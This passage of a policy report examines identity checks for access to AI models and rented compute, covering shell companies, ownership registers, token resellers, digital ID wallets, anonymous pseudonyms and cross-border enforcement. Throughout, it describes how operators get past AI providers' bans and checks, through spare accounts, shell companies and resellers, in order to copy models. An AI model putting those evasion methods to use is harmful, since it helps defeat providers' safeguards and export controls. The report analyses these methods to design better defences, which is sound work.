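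The model uses a steady rate of bans. In practice, Anthropic tries to trace accounts to one organisation and ban them together. Losing all 3,500 accounts at once would interrupt the copying, and replacing them would cost $175,000 at $50 each. But when Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another group of accounts. A well-funded operator can keep spare accounts ready for a mass ban.

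The provider could shorten L by banning accounts on weaker evidence, but it would also ban more honest users. If it had 10 million honest users and wrongly banned one in 10,000 each day, 1,000 of them would lose their accounts daily. Raising p avoids those bans, but it adds some wrong refusals at sign-up. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI currently accepts digital ID, so they can't use it to raise p.

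### Companies that hide their owners

Setting up a shell company takes hours or days and costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Customers usually buy one from a corporate service provider, a business that forms companies for others. International standards require these providers to identify the person who will really own the company.

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether they do. In 2010 and 2011 their team emailed nearly 3,800 of these firms in more than 170 countries and territories, pretending to be 21 consultants from different countries who each wanted a company. Each consultant asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers varied the consultant's nationality and other details at random, so that some looked much riskier than others. They approached each firm twice, at least three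 months apart.

Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report these results:

| Answer | All countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 4,365 | 2,336 |
| Refused the customer | 747 | 324 |
| Asked for photo ID | 1,418 | 62 |
| Offered a company without photo ID | 616 | 274 |
| Total approaches | 7,146 | 2,996 |

Of the firms that replied, 22% offered a company without asking for ID. In the United States, more than 40% did. The researchers calculated that a customer seeking an untraceable company would have to approach, on average, about 11 firms worldwide, 10 in the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), 12 in developing countries and more than 25 in offshore financial centres. Tax havens followed the rules better than the countries that had pressed them hard to reform.

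The firms also took little account of risk. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) found in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that signs of possible corruption made firms less likely to reply but also less likely to follow the rules. Offering to pay extra reduced compliance, and mentioning international law made no significant difference.

A second round in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 approaches, found no improvement. Firms made an offer without requiring ID in 10% of approaches, compared with 8.7% in the first round, and asked for properly certified ID in 5.6%, down from 9.7%. The second round used a different list of firms, so Findley and colleagues treat the comparison as tentative. The experiment also measured offers rather than completed purchases, and some firms might have asked for ID later. Even so, somebody who needed an untraceable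 company could probably have found one by email in an afternoon.

A company bought this way would pass a check that only confirms it exists, and even the firm that formed it may never have known who owned it.

Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. The service offers only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concluded that its purpose was to collect customers' exchanges with American models for training. A digital ID could have confirmed the name of whoever signed the shell company's contracts and still not revealed that MiniMax was behind it.

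A personal digital ID doesn't help find an owner whom nobody has declared. It can confirm that a declared owner is a real person, but someone else may have paid that person to lend their name.

Checking who owns a customer also keeps no one out unless a rule bars certain owners. OpenAI and Google confirmed in July that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report summarised by 台灣產經新聞網. All three parent companies were on a Pentagon list of firms it links to the Chinese military. US export rules did not prohibit the sales, so the subsidiaries had no need to hide their ownership. Anthropic's ownership rule would have excluded them.

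### Registers of owners

Governments have tried to solve this problem by making companies report their owners to a central register. The United States passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021. It originally applied to more than 30 million companies, mostly small ones, which had to give FinCEN the names and other details of their beneficial owners.

In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still had to report, and they could leave out owners who were US persons. A company formed in Delaware therefore doesn't have to report even if somebody in Shanghai owns all of it. Anyone who wants to hide behind a company would naturally form one in the United States rather than register a foreign one there.

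AI companies and cloud providers never had access to the register, which limited what they lost from this change. The law reserved it for government agencies and, with the customer's consent, banks. For the register to help with checks on compute, Congress would have to restore the reporting duty and let cloud providers use the data.

European countries kept their registers of company owners but restricted who could see them. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened the registers to the public, ruling that it interfered too much with owners' privacy. Several countries then closed public access. A 2024 directive gave access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering, and required countries to adopt rules for this access by July 2026. Banks can also use the registers to check their customers.

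The directive also covers people who are about to do business with a company and want to avoid a link to money laundering. A cloud provider might qualify in some cases. But if it wants to know whether a customer is secretly a Chinese laboratory, a national register could reasonably refuse its request, because its concern is export law or copying rather than money laundering. The provider could still ask the customer to obtain and send an official extract.

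A register is also reliable only if its entries are checked. When Findley and colleagues wrote, the public registers in Britain and the EU did not require proof of what owners declared. The British register included a Mr XXXXXX and a Jesus Christ resident in "Heaven". Britain began requiring identity checks for new directors and owners in November 2025, with a transition period for existing ones. The EU directive also requires the authorities that run registers to verify the information.

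Personal digital ID fits well into this kind of reform. If every declared owner had to sign with one, obviously false entries would disappear and searches for a person's companies would be more reliable. The requirement would also deter people from casually lending their names, because their signatures would be on record. But an owner could still hide by paying someone else to sign, just as a user can hide behind an account with a borrowed identity.

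### Company identifiers and business wallets

Some checks on a company need a credential for the company itself. The best-known international identifier is the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis to tell which firms were party to which trades. Anyone can look up an LEI for free and see the company's legal name, address and registration number.

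The record can also name the company's direct and ultimate parents, meaning the companies that include it in their consolidated accounts. Under the November rule on chips, a data centre has to find out where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. An LEI would help with that more than a director's passport would.

Many companies don't have a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), since governments mostly require one for financial transactions. The parent information in an LEI record starts with what the company reports, and the company can give a reason for not naming a parent. The record covers parent companies but not the people who own them, so a shell company that a nominee owns on paper would have no parent to report.

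EU company registers use another identifier, the European Unique Identifier, which links a company to its entry in its home country's register. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed business wallets, which are roughly a company version of the EU digital identity wallet for people. A company could use one to prove its official details, sign documents and show that an employee may act for it. Public authorities would have to accept the wallets, but companies could choose whether to use them.

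In the earlier example of the Tallinn company that wants to rent chips in Finland, a business wallet would let the data centre confirm within seconds that the company exists, that its registration is current and that the director is authorised to place the order. This would stop an impostor from ordering in the name of a respectable firm. The wallet could also hold a signed extract from the ownership register, but the signature would prove only that the register contained that entry. If the company had declared a false owner, the data centre would receive that false name with a valid signature.

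### Resellers that hide their customers

Six of about 30 tenants in an office building in Beijing's Haidian district sell Chinese customers access to Claude, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Because the reseller has the accounts, buyers don't need to borrow an identity or set up a company. Anthropic sees requests from those accounts but doesn't know how many people are behind them.

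A reseller can have quite different kinds of customers. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's, and the network of 20,000 accounts served ordinary customers as well as the laboratories. Banning an account therefore cuts off everyone who used it, whatever they were doing.

Digital ID could help somewhat when customers sign up through an approved reseller. The AI company could require each person to present a signed credential through the reseller when they first sign up. The credential could show that they are a distinct, eligible person without revealing their name. The reseller couldn't invent customers or reuse an old answer, because the wallet signs a fresh random number each time. But the reseller could still pay people to sign up, and the check would not work for automated programs with nobody present.

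This arrangement would also have exposed a practice that Anthropic described in its September report, in which Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Those customers thought they were using a Chinese model, and some sent confidential material, including passwords for a Russian government database and video from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. An EU wallet shows its holder which company is asking for data, so a request from Anthropic would have alerted a customer who thought they were using DeepSeek.

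An unapproved reseller wouldn't ask its customers for credentials, and its accounts would look like those of ordinary individuals. Digital ID can make the accounts more expensive, as in the cost model, but it can't identify the customers who use them. Finding those customers depends on monitoring, or on investigating the reseller.

People who buy from these resellers also take a risk, because some resellers save users' conversations and sell them to AI developers without telling the users. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime trained its models partly on exchanges with Claude that it had bought from such sellers. SenseTime didn't need a Claude account to get them, so Anthropic had no opportunity to check its identity.

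## Privacy, exclusion and surveillance

People who sign up properly and show an ID face different risks from people who buy access through an unapproved reseller. If they show an ID, a thief could steal the ID photo, the company could link their legal name to everything they have typed, and a government could demand both the photo and the linked records. People without an accepted document may be unable to sign up.

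Newer cryptography could let people prove they are eligible without revealing who they are. This would remove much of the privacy risk, but it would make some misuse harder to investigate, and it wouldn't help people without documents.

### Leaked ID photos

In September 2025 the chat platform Discord discovered that someone had got into its customer service system through a compromised device at a contractor, according to its *Notice of Data Incident*. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) reports that about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government ID exposed. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million ID photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Discord had reason to understate the number, and the hackers had reason to overstate it because they wanted a ransom.

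The contractor used the photos to review users' appeals against decisions about their age. Appeals are a weak point of any photo check, because a human reviewer must be able to see the image. The hackers may also have taken names, email addresses and messages to support staff, which would help them connect an ID to an account.

People can replace a stolen password, but not their face. A thief can also use a stolen ID photo to try to pass another company's photo check. The proof a company receives from a digital wallet is much less useful to a thief, because nobody can reuse it.

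The number of photos at risk depends on how long a company keeps them. If it checks 1 million people a year and keeps each photo for a year, a thief who breaks in can take about 1 million photos. If it deletes them after seven days, the thief can take about 19,000. Discord set a seven-day limit in a later test with Persona, the contractor that checks IDs for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, gave OpenAI's limit as one year. However, a company can't recognise a banned person's face after deleting the photo.

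### What the Persona dispute established

In February 2026 three researchers found 2,456 files of Persona's source code, containing no customer records, at a public web address. Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, explained in *Post-incident review* that the code was for the part of Persona's software that runs in a browser, so anyone could already download it in a less readable form. Harris also said the address belonged to a test system without customer data. Persona closed the address 24 minutes after its security team learned of the exposure, and admitted that it had no clear policy against such exposure.

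The code alarmed people because it could run 269 different checks, including one that scored how closely a selfie resembled a politician, and could send reports to FinCEN. But the same code serves all of Persona's customers, so it doesn't show which checks any one of them uses. Some news reports missed this distinction. Gizmodo, for example, wrote that researchers had found Persona checking users' biometric data against government watchlists.

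The researchers also found a server whose address contained "openai-watchlistdb". Public records show it had existed since November 2023, well over a year before OpenAI announced ID checks for developers. Song answered questions about it by email, and one of the researchers published the whole exchange in *the watchers, pt. 2* (celeste, 2026).

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did IDs or selfies leak? | No sign of it | Persona's review; the researchers reported only code |
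| Did Persona screen OpenAI's users? | Yes, by name, birth date and country, against public sanctions and warning lists | Song's emails; public records confirm only that the server existed |
| Did it compare their faces with the lists? | Song says no | His word |
| Did it send their data to FinCEN? | Song says no | His word |
| Can police get the data of people who fail a check? | No answer | None |

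Song also said that more than 99% of matches against lists of politicians and sanctioned people were false, and that 20 entries on the lists caused over 40% of the false matches. People who share a name with one of those entries must have trouble with many companies. Song's description suggests that OpenAI was screening names that nobody had verified. A company can therefore check its users against sanctions lists without asking for ID, although a sanctioned person could avoid detection by typing a false name.

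### A name attached to conversations

The Discord hackers did not get users' private messages. A similar theft from an AI company could be worse if it included both IDs and conversations, because the thief could blackmail people with what they had told a chatbot about their health, marriage or employer.

Persona stores the ID images for Anthropic, while Anthropic stores the conversations, so a thief would have to break into both companies' systems to get both. But Anthropic can look up Persona's records, so the separation does not protect users from Anthropic or from anyone who can force it to cooperate.

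An ID check matters more to someone with a free account who has given only an email address than to a paying customer, whose bank card already carries a name.

A verified name can also point to the wrong person. If someone opens an account with their own ID and then sells it or has it stolen, the record will show their name next to whatever the new user asks. Investigators may trust such a record more than they should, because the identity check was genuine.

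### Government access

Anthropic says it doesn't share identity data beyond its fraud prevention partners, except where the law requires it to respond to "valid legal processes". An investigator could use such a process to find out who wrote a suspicious conversation, such as a request for help with a nerve agent, or to get everything a particular person, such as a journalist, has written. An identity check makes both searches more reliable, but only the first resembles the reason companies give for the check.

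A national digital ID may also let its issuer see who uses AI models and cloud computing. In a country such as China, where the state introduced an internet ID in 2025, the issuer is the government, which might want that information.

A wallet avoids most of this risk, but checking for revoked credentials can still create it. If the company asks the issuer whether a particular credential is still valid, the issuer learns who is signing up for what. Very short-lived credentials would make this check unnecessary, since a wallet that the issuer has blocked can't get a new one.

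### Real people who lost access

The best evidence on exclusion comes from food rations in India, which are far more serious to lose than access to a chatbot. The Public Distribution System provides subsidised grain to about 800 million people. In the state of Jharkhand, the government began requiring a fingerprint check through Aadhaar to stop dealers from stealing grain.

The economists Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar ran a randomised trial there in 132 administrative areas, 87 of which introduced the check first. In the other areas, about 20% of the grain went missing, but at most 3% of ration cards were fake. The check did not reduce theft, and more people went without their rations. The economist Drèze and his co-authors, who called the policy "pain without gain", had reached the same conclusion from a survey of 890 households.

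The check failed partly because dealers were often stealing from real customers. A dealer would take a customer's fingerprint, record a full ration and hand over less, which confirming the customer's identity did not prevent.

In 2017 the state also cancelled ration cards that were not linked to Aadhaar. It called them fake and listed the cancellations among its achievements. Its counts of cancelled cards ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million. The trial's researchers found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards in their sample belonged to real households, according to The Wire. If that share held across the state, between about 260,000 and 1 million real households lost their cards. Households with unlinked cards tended to be poorer, less educated and lower-caste, and nobody told them about the cancellation. One of the cancelled cards belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old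 girl who died that September after prolonged hunger.

In July 2017 the state started using the fingerprint records to reduce deliveries to dealers who appeared to have grain left over. Many of these dealers had already sold the grain. In the areas that had introduced the check first, an additional 1.6 million people, or 13% of beneficiaries, received nothing in the first month. The state suspended the policy within four months.

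Muralidharan and colleagues see a trade-off in this episode, because theft fell while exclusion rose. Drèze and his co-authors reply that the state recovered some past theft only once, and that households bore 49% of the cut in deliveries. The effect on theft had mostly faded within three months, which supports Drèze's reading.

AI companies could make similar mistakes. If most abusers use borrowed accounts, a stricter check on who opened the account will mainly affect honest people, as the fingerprint check did. A company that counted every refusal as a blocked impostor would also repeat Jharkhand's error with the cancelled cards. It could avoid this by contacting a random sample of the people it refused and finding out how many were who they claimed to be.

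Muralidharan and colleagues recommend safeguards against exclusion, including a fallback that works offline. For an AI company, the equivalent might be an in-person check at a post office, or a basic service that needs no ID.

### Revealing one detail

The usual method of selective disclosure relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from some data. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can run the calculation backwards. The method works like this:

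1. The issuer adds a long random number to each detail, such as the name or nationality, and calculates a hash of each combination.
2. It signs the list of hashes and sends everything to the wallet.
3. To prove nationality, the wallet sends the AI company the signed list, the nationality and the random number that belongs to it.
4. The company calculates the hash again and checks that it is on the signed list.

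Without the random numbers, a company could find a birth date by hashing all of the roughly 36,500 dates in the past century.

This method hides the customer's name, but the issuer's signature is the same every time, so it acts as a serial number. Two companies that compared their records could see that they had the same customer, even if both knew only the customer's nationality.

One remedy is for the issuer to provide many copies of the credential, each with new random numbers and a new signature, and for the wallet to use each copy once. Companies then have no repeated numbers or signatures to match. But if the issuer kept a record of which signatures it gave to whom, it could still name the customer when an AI company showed it a signature.

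### Proving a signature without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof solves this problem by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The wallet proves that it holds a credential with a valid signature, but never sends the signature.

A simple version shows how this is possible. Suppose the phone has a secret number, x = 7. Everyone calculates with remainders after division by 23. The phone has published 2^7 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13. To prove that it knows x:

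1. The phone picks a random number, r = 4, and sends 2^4 = 16.
2. The company sends back a random challenge, c = 3.
3. The phone sends s = r + c × x = 4 + 3 × 7 = 25.
4. The company checks that 2^25 and 16 × 13^3 leave the same remainder. Both leave 8.

The company doesn't know r, so it can't work out x from the answer 25 alone. A phone without x could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. With numbers this small, the company could find x by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers with dozens of digits.

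Proofs about credentials are more complicated but follow the same idea. The phone uses new random numbers each time, so two proofs from the same person have nothing in common. Even the issuer can't match them to a credential.

*SoK* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026) describes two ways to build such a system. Issuers can switch to a signature designed for these proofs, or keep today's signatures and have the phone do more computation. Rough estimates in *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet* (Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026) suggest that either would be fast enough. A proof would take about 10 milliseconds if both issuers and phones used new signatures, and about 400 milliseconds if neither changed.

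### One pseudonym per service

A zero-knowledge proof on its own would help anyone trying to copy a model. One eligible person could prove their eligibility repeatedly to open 20,000 accounts, and the AI company could not tell that the same person had opened them all.

To prevent this, the credential can give each person a single pseudonym for each service. Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat (2025), in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, describe how an EU wallet could do so. The credential contains a secret random number, called a seed, which stays the same for life. The wallet calculates:

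pseudonym = F(seed, service, index)

F is a kind of hash that only someone with the seed can calculate. The service is the company's web address, and the index is a counter that can go up to the number of accounts the company allows per person. If it allows three, the index can be 1, 2 or 3. The wallet also sends a zero-knowledge proof that it used the seed from a valid credential, so people can't make up their own pseudonyms.

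Mayrhofer and colleagues define the privacy requirement as a game. A company picks two users, Alice and Bob, and a coin flip decides which of them registers. The company then sees the new pseudonym and guesses whose it is. The system is private if the company does no better than chance, even when the issuer helps the company and it has seen all of Alice's and Bob's other pseudonyms.

In 2024 researchers, including staff from OpenAI and Microsoft, proposed the name "personhood credentials" for credentials that an issuer limits to one per person and that services can't use to link a person's pseudonyms. They were concerned that AI could imitate people online in large numbers. The issuer could be a government, but it doesn't have to be.

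### A worked example

Suppose an AI company may serve only EU citizens and allows one account each. Maria is an Italian citizen who lives in Lisbon.

1. Her wallet creates a seed and sends the Italian issuer a sealed version of it, which the issuer can sign without seeing the seed. The issuer makes sure that Maria has not registered a different seed before.
2. The issuer signs a credential with her name, birth date, nationality and sealed seed.
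3. When she signs up, the AI company sends a random number and a list of the 27 issuers and nationalities it accepts.
4. Her wallet takes the company's web address from the encrypted connection, so that no other site can ask for the same pseudonym. It calculates her pseudonym, say 7f3a.
5. The wallet proves that one of the 27 issuers signed her credential, that her nationality is on the list, that the credential belongs to this phone, and that 7f3a comes from its seed.
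6. The company checks the proof, finds no account or ban under 7f3a, and lets her in.

The company knows that it has one eligible person, but not that she is Maria or even that she is Italian. Hiding the country takes an extra step, because a proof normally reveals which issuer signed the credential. This step adds less than 5 kilobytes of data for up to 64 issuers, according to Flamini and colleagues.

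If Maria tries to open a second account, her wallet produces 7f3a again and the company refuses the request. At another AI company her pseudonym might be c210, and the two companies can't tell that 7f3a and c210 belong to the same person.

Maria would be less anonymous than this suggests. She might pay with a card in her own name, connect from her home internet address and ask the model to improve her CV. The credential only stops the identity check from adding to what the company can already find out.

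Some people could also get around the limit of one account. EU wallets are available to residents as well as citizens, so Maria could have an Italian wallet and a Portuguese one. Unless the issuers compare their records, she would have two seeds and could open two accounts. A second account would hardly help someone copy a model, but it would give a banned user another chance.

### What the company can no longer do

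Pseudonyms work well for keeping out banned users. If the company bans Maria's pseudonym, 7f3a, she can't use the same wallet to return, even if she has a new phone or email address, because her seed stays the same. Today's photo checks can do this only by searching a store of faces. For the ban to last, the issuer must never let her replace her seed, even if she says she has lost it.

Enforcing a ban across several companies is harder, because each company sees a different pseudonym for the same person. The companies could agree to use a common name in place of their web addresses, so that each person had the same pseudonym at all of them. Austria's digital ID already gives people separate identifiers for different sectors. But a shared pseudonym would also let the companies compare what a person did at each of them. As a compromise, the wallet could send a common pseudonym to an independent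 body, which would reveal only whether it was on a ban list.

Sanctions screening doesn't work with a pseudonym, because the lists contain names. Mayrhofer and colleagues exclude any use where the law requires KYC. A bank or another organisation could screen Maria and sign a credential showing that she is not on a list. It would have to renew the credential often, since governments can add names at any time, and someone would still have to sort out the false matches.

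The main drawback is that investigations become harder. If Maria asked for help with an attack, the company could close her account but could not tell the police her name. The police would have to trace her through her payment details or internet address, as they do now when an account has only an email address.

Flamini and colleagues point out that people could lend anonymous credentials without anyone noticing. Tying each credential to a key inside the phone makes this harder to do on a large scale, and allowing one pseudonym per service limits each lender to one account on that service. But an investigator who finds 5,000 lent accounts can't identify the lenders to ask who paid them.

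### Naming a user by court order

A partial remedy is to give the AI company the name in a form it can't read. At sign-up, Maria's wallet would encrypt her name with the public key of an independent authority. It would also prove, in zero knowledge, that the encrypted name was the one in her credential, so she couldn't substitute a false one. The company would store the encrypted name next to 7f3a. If a court approved, the authority would decrypt only that name.

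This would still allow a conversation to be traced to a person, but would make it difficult to start with a person and find their conversations. Police who suspected a journalist could not find her conversations by giving the company her name, because the company would not know which account was hers. They might get around this by asking the authority to decrypt every name, so its rules would have to forbid bulk requests.

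The authority's key would be a valuable target, since a thief who had both it and the company's records could learn the name of everyone who had signed up. Three organisations could each hold part of the key, so that decrypting a name would require any two of them. But this would not protect users from a government that controlled two of the organisations. Decryption would also reveal only who signed up for an account, and that person may have sold it.

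The seed is also a weak point, because anyone who obtained it, perhaps from a seized phone, could calculate Maria's pseudonym at every service and find accounts she opened years ago.

For fraud, the EDPS recommends first connecting suspicious transactions without identifying the user, then identifying the user only if the investigation requires it. An AI company could likewise review all activity under one pseudonym and ask for a name only after it found signs of serious misuse. Requiring a name from the start would be reasonable for hacking tools, because one session may be enough to do damage. Companies that rent thousands of chips have a much weaker claim to anonymity than people who use a chatbot.

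### The argument over the EU wallet

The EU law behind the digital identity wallet requires its technical framework to support unlinkability, meaning that others can't connect a person's separate uses of the wallet. Cryptographers complained that the standards the European Commission chose could not provide this. Those standards use signed hashes, which can act as a serial number because they stay the same each time a credential is shown. Issuing single-use copies of the credential only partly fixes the problem.

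The Commission did not adopt zero-knowledge proofs, reportedly because current phones did not suit them, the technology was immature and there were no standards. The wallet also has to meet the EU's high assurance level, which limits the choice of cryptography. The main difficulty with phones is that their security chips support only older signatures. Critics addressed this in *Follow-up to Cryptographers’ Feedback on the EUDI ARF* (2024). By June 2026, Flamini and colleagues considered it solved and said the remaining obstacle was standards, which were in progress.

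Critics have won some changes. The Commission is testing zero-knowledge proofs in its separate age-verification app and discussing their later use in the wallet. The law also requires companies to register what data they will request. It gives users a record of what they have shared and an easy way to report suspicious requests.

The basic design has not changed. Moro (2026) found that the project had shown "limited intent" to adopt anonymous credentials. Version 3.0 of the wallet's technical framework, released around the same time as amended rules in July, moved the project towards testing and certification. Later versions should bring only small changes, according to Biometric Update's *Conformance framework for EU Digital Identity Wallets arrives with ARF v3.0*. So the first wallets will probably launch without the protection the critics wanted.

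Privacy authorities have largely sided with the critics. In its *Response to ARF Discussion topics*, Spain's AEPD recommended zero-knowledge proofs as the default for all transactions. The EDPS would rather delay the wallet than launch it without full privacy protection, or at least wants a design that allows the protection to be added soon. It also objected to letting countries decide whether wallets must show users, when a company requests data, which data that company is allowed to request.

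A company that accepts the EU digital identity wallet may not refuse a pseudonym unless EU or national law requires it to identify the user. No such law currently seems to cover ordinary chatbots, and an American export rule probably wouldn't count. OpenAI could therefore ask a German customer to prove their nationality through the wallet, but might not be able to require their name.

### Would pseudonymous checks be an improvement?

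Civil liberties advocates make a strong case that, even with cryptographic protections, easier identity checks will lead to more of them. Companies that ask for a photo of a passport lose customers because taking one is annoying, but approving a request with a fingerprint takes a second, so companies would have little reason not to ask. The EDPS expects that wallets without effective controls could lead companies to collect far more personal data than they do now.

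Even a perfect pseudonym leaves people dependent on the issuer. Mayrhofer and colleagues want to prevent an issuer from blocking individual pseudonyms, but a government could still refuse or revoke a person's credential. If most AI services required a credential, that person would lose access to all of those services at once. As Gizmodo argues, AI tools are becoming the way people use much of the internet, so any restriction on access deserves close scrutiny.

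Supporters of checks can answer that users aren't anonymous now. AI companies have their email and internet addresses, often their card details, and the full text of what they write. A company that can't limit people to one account has to deal with abuse in other ways, such as reading more conversations, blocking whole countries or banning people on suspicion. A pseudonymous credential could reduce the need for all of these. Supporters can also point out that identity checks let OpenAI give security researchers more capable tools.

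Both arguments are good, but they apply to different people. A researcher who already has to send OpenAI a passport photo would gain privacy by sending a signed proof instead. Someone who now needs only an email address to use a chatbot would gain very little, and would depend on the government to keep using it.

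## Enforcement across borders

A government issues the credentials in a digital wallet, but its authority mostly stops at its border, and its citizens and companies can do business elsewhere. A Chinese company that can't buy American chips can rent them in Malaysia through a firm in Singapore. China, Singapore, Malaysia and the United States each have some authority over the deal, but none can check all of it.

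### One rental, four countries

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, recorded AI hardware contracts worth about $13.3 billion in 2024 and 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). One of its customers was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes a $1.1 billion agreement with Apex that added 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity. A petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second. Even if the chips use four-bit numbers, the shortest Nvidia's Blackwell chips support, the added capacity comes to about 179 million TPP, or roughly 15 times the threshold in the November rule.

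These records don't prove that anyone broke the law. The total includes deposits, loans and overlapping entries. Reuters, which reviewed the records, couldn't establish which deals went ahead or who used the computing power. Both companies deny breaking US export rules, and most such rentals were legal at the time (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, July 2026).

The table follows a hypothetical deal with a similar structure, in which the Chinese parent wants to hide its role.

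| Step | Who has authority | Identity evidence | Who can punish a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company forms a subsidiary in Singapore | Singapore | The parent's registration papers and the directors' IDs | Singapore |
| The subsidiary orders compute from a Singapore cloud company | Singapore, and the US if the chips are American | An extract from the company register and a director's signature | Singapore for fraud; the US if the lie was meant to get around export rules |
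| The cloud company's Malaysian branch buys chips from a supplier in California | The US and Malaysia | The buyer's statement about who will use them | The US, if it can reach the buyer or its assets |
| A data centre in Malaysia runs the chips | Malaysia, and the US over the chips | Contracts between the companies | Malaysia; the US can cut off further supplies |
| Engineers in China log in | China | A password or key from the subsidiary | In practice, only China |

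A national digital ID would appear only in the first two steps, and it might not belong to anyone from the parent company. Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who lives there. Foreigners without Singpass, the national digital ID, must form a company through a registered agent. The cloud company could therefore receive a valid Singpass signature from a local director whom the parent company had hired for the purpose.

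A parent company may not need to hide its ownership. Apex openly belonged to Alibaba, and the US government didn't put it on the Entity List until November 23. Nvidia says it strictly follows the government's lists of sanctioned companies and prohibited users, but a check against those lists on November 22 would not have flagged Apex.

The chain is shorter for access to a model. The Singapore subsidiary opens an account with an American AI company and gives the access key to its staff in China. If no export rule bars the sale, lying about who owns the subsidiary is only a breach of contract. The AI company can close the account, but it would probably not find it worthwhile to sue in Singapore.

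### What the investigators could do

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025, its agents inspected the company together with Singaporean police and interviewed its then chief executive, Alice Huang. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The department put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List 17 months after the inspection, which was enough time for five consecutive 90-day training runs.

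American agents needed Singapore's help to inspect a company there, and the two governments are enforcing different laws. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said investigators were examining whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). They had already questioned Huang and released her because they found no basis for prosecution. Wong also said he didn't want companies to use Singapore to get around American export controls, but Singapore's courts can convict people only under Singaporean law.

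The Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List without a conviction. It listed these companies because it saw a "significant risk" that they were involved in diverting chips or would become involved, without claiming to have proved that they had diverted any. They now need a licence for anything covered by US export rules, which the department will normally refuse. The low standard of proof makes the list quick to use and hard to escape by disputing the evidence, but it also means that a listing can ruin an innocent company. Alibaba says it will pursue all legal avenues. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

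Local authorities can deal with smuggled hardware more easily than with remote access, because whoever ships a server usually has to lie to customs, while logging in to one requires no customs declaration. A Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

### Recognising digital IDs inside the EU

Many of these difficulties arise because governments have no duty to trust or help each other. The EU has gone furthest in solving this for digital ID. Under its 2014 law, a country can submit its digital ID to the European Commission, and experts from other member states can examine how it works, including how it enrols people. Once the Commission puts the ID on its official list, public bodies in the other countries have 12 months to start accepting it. To qualify, the ID must meet at least the "substantial"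 assurance level, or a higher level if the service requires one.

The law also gives each country a reason to enrol people carefully, because a government that negligently issues an ID with the wrong person's details can be liable for the damage this causes across the border. If someone breaches the system, the government has to suspend the affected part and inform the other countries. A Finnish public body that accepts an Estonian ID can therefore rely on Estonia's liability and its duty to report breaches, as well as on the digital signature.

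An American company can check the same signature, but it isn't part of this arrangement. EU governments have to warn each other about a breach, but they don't have to warn American cloud providers. The EU's procedure for recognising electronic signature services from outside the bloc doesn't cover national digital IDs.

International agreements on digital ID have so far been much weaker. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2020 and promised to try to make their digital ID systems work together. The EU and Canada signed a memorandum on digital credentials in December 2025, which provides for cooperation but doesn't require either side to accept the other's IDs. Neither agreement appears to address access to AI models or compute. The passport chip is still the nearest thing to a global system, since any company with the issuing country's key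 can check the chip's signature.

### A good signature on a doubtful enrolment

A valid signature proves which government issued a credential, but not how carefully that government checked the holder or what it required of them. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, has sold citizenship to foreigners for about $130,000. The EU ended visa-free travel for Vanuatu's citizens in December 2024 because it was worried about the buyers.

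A Chinese engineer who bought Vanuatu citizenship last year could present a genuine passport with a valid signature. Under the American rule on deemed exports, which uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, he would count as a citizen of Vanuatu. Neither he nor the Vanuatu government would have to lie. A provider that wanted to exclude him would have to ask where he lived and whom he worked for.

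States sometimes issue genuine documents for false identities. British police said that the two Russian intelligence officers accused of poisoning Sergei Skripal, a former spy, in Salisbury in 2018 had travelled on genuine Russian passports in false names. A state that wanted its laboratories to copy a foreign model could issue valid credentials to 20,000 invented citizens, each with a different face. It could also record false owners in its company register. Better cryptography would not help, because the signatures would be genuine.

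An AI company would have to treat the issuer itself as a source of risk. It could:

- watch for a sudden rise in accounts from one issuer
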